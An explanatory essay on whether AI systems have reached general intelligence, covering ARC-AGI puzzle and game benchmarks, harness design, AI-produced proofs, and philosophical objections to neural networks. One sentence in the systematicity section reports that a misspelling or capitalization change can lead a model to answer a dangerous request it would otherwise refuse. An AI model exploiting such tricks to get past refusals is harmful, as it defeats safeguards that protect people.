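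ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles need no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children usually have by the age of four, such as that objects persist.

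Here is a very small puzzle of this kind, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 5 0 0 |
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 | 7 0 1 |
| 2 0 0 | 2 3 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 0 6 | 0 0 0 |

The rule "move every colour to the bottom row" fits both examples but fails on the test, because the 5 and the 7 would need the same cell. If the colours are solid objects that fall, the 7 lands first and the 5 lands on top of it. The answer is then 0 0 0, 5 0 0, 7 0 1, from the top row to the bottom. Neither example shows one object landing on another, so the solver has to supply that idea. Real puzzles can have up to 30 rows and columns, and each follows a different rule.

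The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly on the puzzles until companies trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps, and takes people about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. By November 2026, the best models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

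Some of this probably came from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning matched green to 3 and magenta to 6. ARC-AGI uses this color code, but the prompt included neither the code nor any mention of the test. Developers can also use a model to generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the results.

### Games without instructions

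ARC Prize therefore changed the format. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small video games on a grid of 64 × 64 cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and teaches the basics, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, ten per game, and kept only the games that at least two people finished. This is what it means when it says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person does much worse. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the logs of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

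The score depends on how many actions the player takes:

score for a level = (h/a)²

Here a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median for the people who completed that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. ARC Prize limits the credit for beating the baseline, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for many failures. Later levels count for more. The levels in a five-level game have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

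When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. A small network trained to predict which actions would change the screen had scored 12.58% in a trial contest the previous summer, though with different games. GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% in July. This was still very poor, since a system that matched people on the first of five levels in every game and finished no others would score 6.7%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% two weeks after GPT-5.6, and Astra came out in September.

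| Model | Month of 2026 | Standard harness | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness figures for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 99.1% in November, so three companies had models above 97%.

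Astra also needed fewer actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even when it solved a game. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

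In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened on the screen. Astra had to discover the rules of each game while playing it, so this is hard to describe as recalling a stored skill.

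### What the harness changes

A language model doesn't remember anything between requests unless the harness puts it back into the input. OpenAI investigated the standard harness in July because GPT-5.6 had solved open problems in mathematics but could barely play these games. The harness kept a record of past moves with brief notes, but discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out each game again on every turn.

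OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning in the input and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. ARC Prize now reports results with similar settings alongside its standard results. With these settings, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard harness.

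TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, since they ran in different harnesses. But the headline goes too far, because reaching 99.9% took both a better model and a better memory. In the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as GPT-5.6, and even with OpenAI's settings, GPT-5.6 fell far short of a perfect score on the easier public games.

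The contents of the harness also matter. OpenAI's settings, which it also uses in its ordinary products, include no advice about puzzles. By contrast, researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness contains some of its builders' understanding of the games, so they deserve part of the credit for a high score.

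ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants to test every company's model the same way and thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself which notes to keep. This is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but OpenAI's settings seem fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move.

### Ability or practice?

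Astra can't have memorised the games in the official test, which ARC Prize keeps private and designed to differ from the 25 public ones. But AI companies may have trained their models on many similar games. If so, a high score would show that a model is good at learning small puzzle games, which is a much narrower ability than being able to learn any task.

There is some evidence that Claude Opus 5's gains on ARC-AGI-3 may come partly from training on similar games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though the results can't show what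 data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that they don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. The results are consistent with both explanations, and a handful of games is too few to decide between them.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, mostly do badly on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.42%. Little of what helps these models solve the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 carried over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. Their size, training and harness may all contribute to the gap.

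Specially designed systems can get much more out of open models. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest, whose entries had to run without an internet connection, Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' entry at the contest's midpoint used a small open language model that wrote and ran Python code to solve each game. However, people who knew the type of game had chosen this approach.

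Before any model did well, Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. ARC Prize has kept to that view, calling Astra meaningful progress and a step change. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of the world. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

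In 2024, Chollet proposed a different criterion for AGI, which is that nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under this criterion, ARC Prize can fairly keep replacing its tests as long as ordinary people still find the new ones easy. The next test may not meet that condition. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test the invention of new ideas. If most people also fail it, a machine's failure won't show that the machine is less general than they are.

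### New mathematics

A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, as it might have with a puzzle. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that AI solved several open problems in 2026, including the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed, and the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. Both were among the seven Millennium Prize problems.

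In three dimensions, Hadwiger's 1957 conjecture is that eight slightly smaller copies of any solid shape with no dents are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because it has eight corners and a smaller cube can't cover two of them at once. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional version by 1955, but the three-dimensional one stayed open until researchers at Google and the University of Illinois used Gemini 4 Carbon to prove it. The model found the proof with very little human help, and a second system based on the same model translated it for the proof checker Lean.

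Astra itself has contributed to work on prime numbers. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped lower it to 186.

These results are strong evidence against the view that language models only recombine memorised answers. Finding a long proof also takes planning and the ability to abandon a bad approach, which are useful well beyond mathematics. ARC Prize similarly says that the proofs and its games draw on the same abilities, namely setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. This is plausible, but confirming it would take transfer experiments, because two tasks can fit the same description without relying on the same skill.

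All these problems also came from people, and a program could check the answers. Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences told Nakanune.ru that AI has not yet shown it can formulate scientific problems itself. The proofs are therefore limited evidence of generality, although most people have never formulated an important scientific problem either.

No single system did all of this. An internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) rightly concludes that the combined abilities of several systems are not evidence that any one of them is general.

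### Office work

Astra's scores are far lower on many tests of practical work. These are from OpenAI's announcement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer-based tasks) | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% | 37.1% |

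OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, and their designers may have chosen tasks that existing AI found hard, so Astra's scores are not enough to conclude that it is a brilliant mathematician and a mediocre office worker. Astra is close to the level of skilled office workers if they would score 45% on AutomationBench, but far below it if they would score 95%.

Changes between models are better evidence of unevenness. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra better than GPT-5.6 at long pieces of knowledge work but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. If a single general ability accounted for all these scores, a model that improved so much at mathematics and puzzles should not have got worse at customer service. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likewise credits the later GPT-6.2 Astra with more intelligence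 but finds it less useful in many ways, and continues to work mostly with Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but it concerns ordinary work rather than a benchmark.

Small differences between published scores don't mean much. TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said most tests vary by a few points depending on the version of the model and the set-up. Variation of that size could explain a close ranking between two models, but not the gap between 97.6% and 41.4%.

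### Bodies and memories

Some proposed tests of general intelligence need a robot. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Astra has no body, so it can't take this test alone. It could direct a robot, but success would then also depend on the robot's cameras and hands, and on how fast the model could respond to a cup starting to tip over. ARC-AGI-3 avoids these problems because it takes place on a screen where nothing moves until the player acts.

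Learning on the job is a more serious gap, because it is a mental ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides that versatility and skill into ten abilities, based on a theory psychologists use for human intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score.

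| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Astra would surely do better on reasoning. But a model that still scored zero for storing memories couldn't get above 90%. Weighting every ability equally is also debatable. A person who scored perfectly on everything else but couldn't form new memories would find most jobs impossible, so 90% probably overstates how general such a system is.

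Hendrycks and colleagues treat very long inputs and search tools as workarounds for this weakness, and companies have since improved them. In OpenAI's Codex, Astra can keep notes when its input fills up and search the earlier material, so it can find out why a repair failed last week. The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows that saved reasoning and summaries are enough to learn a game. But people's successful attempts took a median of eight minutes, whereas a new employee keeps improving for months, and much of what they learn, such as which complaints are urgent, is hard to put into notes.

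### Has AGI arrived?

Some people thought so before Astra. In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. No person is perfect, knows every subject or has every mental ability.
3. Therefore, general intelligence doesn't require any of these things.
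4. Language models now show enough breadth and depth that, if a person showed the same, nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence.

The first three steps are sound, and they answer objections that rely on a single silly mistake. Step 4 is weaker. A person who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly learn to run a filing system, so people reasonably infer the second ability from the first. The uneven scores suggest that this inference is less reliable for a language model. The argument needs direct evidence of breadth, and there was much less of it in February, when no leading model could score 1% on ARC-AGI-3.

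After Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the beginning of the AGI era and said "I do think we're there". AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal, points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. According to Semafor, Huang had already said the same in the spring, so his view can't depend on what Astra did later.

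AGI Society assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. For that test, AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models. Nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks that Marcus had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage in 2024. They agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Some now look achievable:

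- Learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours is close to what ARC-AGI-3 measures. GPT-5.6 has also won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after its training data ended.
- Turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check is part of what AI did for the Navier–Stokes and Hadwiger results, though the task says "arbitrary" proofs.

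Other tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. Three require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. Since a system may fail only two of the ten tasks, it must manage at least one of these three, which very few people could do. A machine could therefore match a typical adult at everything and still fail, so the list is a good test of ability well above the human average but a poor test of whether a system meets the definition that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

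This part of the dispute would continue even if everyone agreed on what Astra can do. Marcus and Huang could both watch it prove a theorem and mishandle a spreadsheet, and still disagree about whether AGI requires the skill of an average adult or that of a prizewinner. Agreeing on its abilities also wouldn't settle whether making coffee counts, whether a model may use a harness, or whether it matters that the model read far more text than any person. Goertzel's complaint to Musser that Astra lacks a "creative spark" is partly this kind of disagreement, because it is unclear what Astra would have to produce to satisfy him.

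Other disagreements are factual, and researchers could settle them. Ning and Kamradt disagree about whether practice on similar games explains much of the rise in puzzle scores. Testing systems on a larger set of unfamiliar games would help answer this. Human scores on AutomationBench would show how far Astra is from an office worker. To find out whether notes can replace long-term memory, a company could give a model and a new employee the same job for three months and compare how much each improved.

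## Are there reasons why neural networks could never be generally intelligent?

A poor test score shows only what one system can't do yet. Some critics argue more broadly that no neural network of the kind engineers build, or none that learns the way current ones do, could ever be generally intelligent. Since the human brain is also a network of neurons, these critics have to identify something that brains have and these artificial networks can't have.

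### "John loves Mary"

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument of this kind in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. It goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John".
2. A symbol system explains this, because it builds both thoughts from the same parts by the same rule.
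3. Nothing about neural networks guarantees it. A network could represent one of the thoughts but not the other.
4. Therefore, neural networks don't explain human thought, except as hardware on which a symbol system could run.

Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a system that represents "John loves Mary" with separate features for John as subject, loving, and Mary as object. In such a system, "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has exactly the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Giving every complete relationship its own feature would remove the confusion, but 1,000 names and 100 verbs would then require 100 million features, one for each possible sentence of this form. A symbol system would need only 1,100 symbols.

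The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted the challenge and proposed representing people and roles as lists of numbers and multiplying each person by a role. For example, John could be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), with the role of lover as (1, 0) and beloved as (0, 1). Multiplying every number in a person's list by every number in a role's list gives a 2 × 2 table. For "John loves Mary", adding the table for John as lover to the table for Mary as beloved puts 1s in the top left and bottom right corners, while "Mary loves John" puts them in the other two. A network can therefore represent the two thoughts differently using the same parts, although somebody has to design it that way.

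Symbol systems may not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's reply that a system can build thoughts out of parts and still be unable to rearrange them. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, concede that someone could write a grammar in which only certain names can come first. They consider such a grammar contrived, whereas a network could have the same gap without anyone intending it.

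The argument could also be sound without ruling out AGI. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network can implement a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. They objected that the network would then add nothing to the theory of the mind, but AGI doesn't have to explain how people think. Unexpected gaps in its abilities would still make a machine unreliable on new tasks, and researchers can test for those gaps.

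### Training a network to be systematic

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, tried to close the gaps by training. They showed 25 people 14 examples of made-up words paired with rows of coloured circles. One word might mean "red", and another might mean "repeat the previous colour three times". The participants then answered ten new instructions with 80.7% accuracy. A standard network trained on many similar languages, each with randomly generated rules, got 82.4% right with its weights fixed during the test. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%.

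Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but later tests found gaps. Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the most systematic version of the network on 100 random instructions in the same kind of language, trying every pairing of words and colours. It was right every time on 51 instructions, some of the time on 24 and never on 25. It could learn a word for repeating a colour two to eight times, the range it had been trained on, but not once or nine times. A new network trained without examples of four repetitions couldn't reliably learn a word for four, even though its training included three and five.

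*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) found that 179 of the 200 languages used to check a neural network combined rules in ways that had already appeared in its training. In the worst case, the network confused "twice" with "three times" and answered only 41% of the questions correctly.

These are serious failures for a network that is supposed to have learned to be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't give the same instructions to people, so the comparison with humans is partly a guess. Still, it is hard to believe that a person who had learned "three times" and "five times" would not understand "four times".

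Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, think critics should hold networks to the standard that people meet. People, like networks, let what they know about the world distort their logic. Language models also produce a great deal that is new. About 67% of the sentences GPT-2 wrote had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues still see a gap between networks and people. For example, a misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

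Some of the remaining difficulty arises because the parts of a problem can interfere with each other. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven networks to turn one 6 × 6 grid of digits into another by shifting rows and columns and rotating small blocks. The largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles, but only 55.3% of puzzles whose moves partly cancelled each other out and 15.8% of the hardest of these. Its score recovered when the researchers limited the interference or supplied every move but the last.

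But the largest of these networks had 88 million weights, about a two-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The smallest, with about a million weights, solved 16.1% of the interfering puzzles and 0.25% of the hardest. Scores rose steadily with size, so the failures don't look like evidence of a limit in principle. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) likewise reports that small language models may carry out individual steps reliably but struggle to choose and order them, and leaves open whether this applies to larger models.

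Older tests no longer reveal much about large models. In SCAN, a system learns "jump" and "walk twice" and then has to carry out "jump twice". *ORDER* (2026) notes that modern language models mostly pass because the rules appear in their training text. ARC-AGI-3 avoids that problem because its later levels combine rules that the player discovered in earlier ones, and the best models now complete nearly all of those levels. Giving Goodale and Mascarenhas's instructions to both people and the leading models would be a more direct test. If the models handled every word, colour and length as evenly as people do, the objection would mostly fail as a claim about behaviour.

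### A proof that learning takes too long

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly build a human-like mind by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method that anyone will ever invent. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that has a reasonable chance of satisfying

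Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a person might show any of five, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time. A only has to do better than random choice by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n.

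According to their theorem, no method can do this in a time that grows only as a power of n. The proof works by contradiction:

1. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a certain puzzle is intractable. The solver can draw samples of data in which every string of bits has a label, 0 or 1. Either some short program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to work out which is true.
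2. Suppose a fast method for Ingenia's task existed. The solver could give it the puzzle's data, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on new samples.
3. If the program beat chance, the labels would be predictable. If repeated attempts all failed, they almost certainly wouldn't be. The method would therefore solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible.

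Like many such results, the theorem relies on the widely held but unproved assumption that a large class of problems, called NP-hard, has no fast general solution. The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 did not disprove this assumption, but it weakened the case for equating "intractable" with "astronomically slow".

The main problem arises when the solver gives Ingenia's method the puzzle's data. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) points out that a method for learning human behaviour only has to work on human behaviour. The puzzle's data can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, including the output of a cryptographic code, while human behaviour is much more regular. For example, records of human chess games follow the rules of chess.

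Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would imply that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks were doing well by 2012, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. This rebuttal seems decisive, because the theorem shows only that no method can quickly learn every pattern. Computer scientists already knew that, and human behaviour might be one of the patterns that a machine can learn.

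The proof's defenders could try to show that human behaviour contains patterns that are hard to learn. People can carry out complicated algorithms, for instance, but they usually need pen and paper, and a record of the written steps would make the algorithm easier to learn. A repaired proof would also have to allow for learners that start with helpful biases, as convolutional networks do for images.

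Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing AI fails to meet even their theorem's low standard. That looks wrong, at least for text. Writing the next word is a kind of behaviour, and the text so far is the situation. By the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 14%, while a random choice from its vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would be right about 0.003% of the time. No single success can contradict the theorem, though, because it concerns how the work grows with n. An AGI also wouldn't have to behave like a person.

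### Can a system learn about the world from text?

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, thinks neural networks can reach human-level intelligence but that predicting text is the wrong way to train them. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To plan, a system needs a world model, which predicts what its actions will do.
2. Text leaves out most of what people learn about the world by watching it and acting in it.
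3. Therefore, a system that learns only by predicting text won't plan or understand the physical world as people do, however large it is.

LeCun often compares language models with a four-year-old, who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two million bytes a second, the child has received about 10^14 bytes through the eyes. That is roughly as much data as all the text a large language model learns from, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. But bytes are a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision is much like the next, while people write down what they think is worth saying. Children who are blind from birth also learn to plan and to understand objects, without most of that data.

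LeCun also argues that errors accumulate as a model writes. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, that is about 1 in 22,000. The formula assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Models trained by reinforcement learning often do recover, and the long proofs of 2026 would be almost impossible if the formula described them.

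Learning to predict sequences can also produce a world model. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to represent the board internally by predicting moves. But the moves in Othello determine the state of a small board exactly, whereas the state of a kitchen is much harder to recover from descriptions.

LeCun's alternative, which he set out in 2022, is called a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It learns by making this error small:

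‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

Here x is a video of the present, a is an action, and y is a video of what happens next. E is a network that summarises a video as a list of numbers, and P predicts the next summary from the current one. Because P doesn't have to predict every pixel, E can leave out details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. E could also make the error zero by giving every video the same summary, so designers have to add safeguards. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the summary of a goal image. MuZero also plans with a learned model, but it learned that model from game scores and outcomes.

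In 2025 LeCun's team at Meta trained a version called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories used it to pick up and place new objects, succeeding 65–80% of the time. LeCun left Meta later that year to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that develops world models. The robot result is promising, but moving a cup across a table is much simpler than running a kitchen, and the result doesn't show that a language model couldn't learn to do the same.

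LeCun's argument applies less to the leading models now that they learn from images and rewards as well as text. Their results on ARC-AGI-3 are strong evidence that they can plan in simple simulated worlds. It is much less clear whether they understand the physical world. A fair test would compare how well a language model and a person, each controlling the same robot remotely, could do chores in an unfamiliar house. If the model did about as well as the person, it would be hard to maintain that its training had left out something essential.

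### Does intelligence need a body?

Hubert Dreyfus had a deeper objection to AI than his complaint about first steps. He developed it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), and it goes roughly like this:

1. What a word or a fact means depends on the situation.
2. A machine that has only facts and rules needs more rules to recognise the situation, then more rules to apply those, and so on without end.
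3. People avoid this regress because their bodies, skills and needs make some things matter to them from the start.
4. Therefore, a machine without anything like a human body and human needs can't understand everyday situations.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already given an example of the problem. In a story about a child looking for a toy box, "The box was in the pen" must refer to a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought no translation program could use such knowledge, because there are endlessly many such facts. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this one without engineers having listed the relevant facts for them.

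The regress is a serious problem for programs that look up explicit rules, the kind Dreyfus mainly criticised. A trained network can respond to the whole context at once, much as Dreyfus thought people do. By 1988, he and his brother Stuart were more sympathetic to neural networks than to symbolic AI. But they believed that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared human needs and emotions and had a similar body that could be injured.

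The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and could not use her hands to read Braille, yet she had learned a great deal about the world from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that Madeleine still had feelings and a body that people could move around. This is fair, but it makes the requirement much weaker. If such limited physical experience is enough, it is less obvious that a machine needs a human-like body rather than just some way of interacting with the world.

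A defender of Dreyfus could say that language models get their background from the writing of people who had bodies. That is probably true, but knowledge acquired this way can still be useful. The more interesting cases are those that people rarely describe, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass. If a model with no body could reliably judge what matters in everyday situations that nobody had written about, Dreyfus's conclusion would be false. If it did well only in situations that people had written about, that would be some evidence that he was right.

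### Learning after training

A simpler objection is that a general intelligence must be able to get better at a new job through practice, whereas a language model's weights don't change after training. This is true of how companies run their models today, but it isn't inherent to neural networks. Engineers could update the weights every night if that were safe and useful, but they mostly don't, partly because new training tends to damage old skills.

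Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two. It quickly forgot almost everything about adding one. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind reduced the damage by protecting the weights that mattered most to the old task. While learning a new task, their network tries to minimise

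E_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here E_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task. Fᵢ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and λ sets how strongly the formula protects old skills. The formula acts like a set of springs, with the stiffest attached to the weights the old task depends on most. But every new task stiffens more springs, which leaves the network less able to change its weights to learn the next one.

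In 2025 researchers at MIT built SEAL, a system in which a language model reads a passage, writes its own notes on it and then trains on the notes. The model's accuracy on questions about the passages, without being able to see them, rose from 32.7% to 47.0%. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on questions about the earlier ones.

Hoy and colleagues' results with GRPO and Raviv and colleagues' word-learning network suggest that forgetting is not inevitable, but four tasks and a child's vocabulary are much less than people learn in a career. A model that kept improving at a real job for months without losing its other skills would refute the objection, whether it improved through changes to its weights or by keeping very good notes.

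### Sublime's list

In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) adds several engineering objections and concludes that current neural networks are a poor basis for AGI. Sublime expects an AGI to surpass people at every intellectual task, a higher standard than most definitions set, but the limits would also matter for a less capable system.

| Limit, according to Sublime | Does it still hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
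| A network has fixed inputs and outputs | Only in a narrow sense. Tokens can represent pictures or a robot's movements, as they did in Gato, and a model can write code to operate other programs. |
| Changing a network's design means training it again from scratch | No. Engineers had already found ways around this by 2019. |
| Training needs a measure of success with a usable slope | No. Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies need only a score. |
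| Many complex tasks have no clear measure of success | Yes. This is still a problem for most work outside mathematics and programming. |
| Networks can't learn symbols and hard rules | Mostly no. Models write programs and formal proofs, though nothing in a network forces it to follow a rule. |
| Networks need enormous amounts of data | Yes, especially for language. |

The claim about training from scratch was already wrong when Sublime made it. Over ten months ending in 2019, OpenAI trained a network to play the video game *Dota 2*. The company changed the network or the game's details more than 20 times, each time keeping what the network had learned.

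A better objection is that neural networks need too much data. Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a person learns language from 10 million to 100 million words, and say that language models are much less impressive when trained on that amount. A network that became fluent from as little language as a child does would remove this objection.

Sublime also argues that repeated self-training can't cause an intelligence explosion because, with a fixed design and a fixed problem, each round improves the network less than the last, until progress stops. This is plausible, but Sublime assumes that the gains shrink and gives no derivation. Even if they do shrink, progress could stop well above human level, as it did when AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go.
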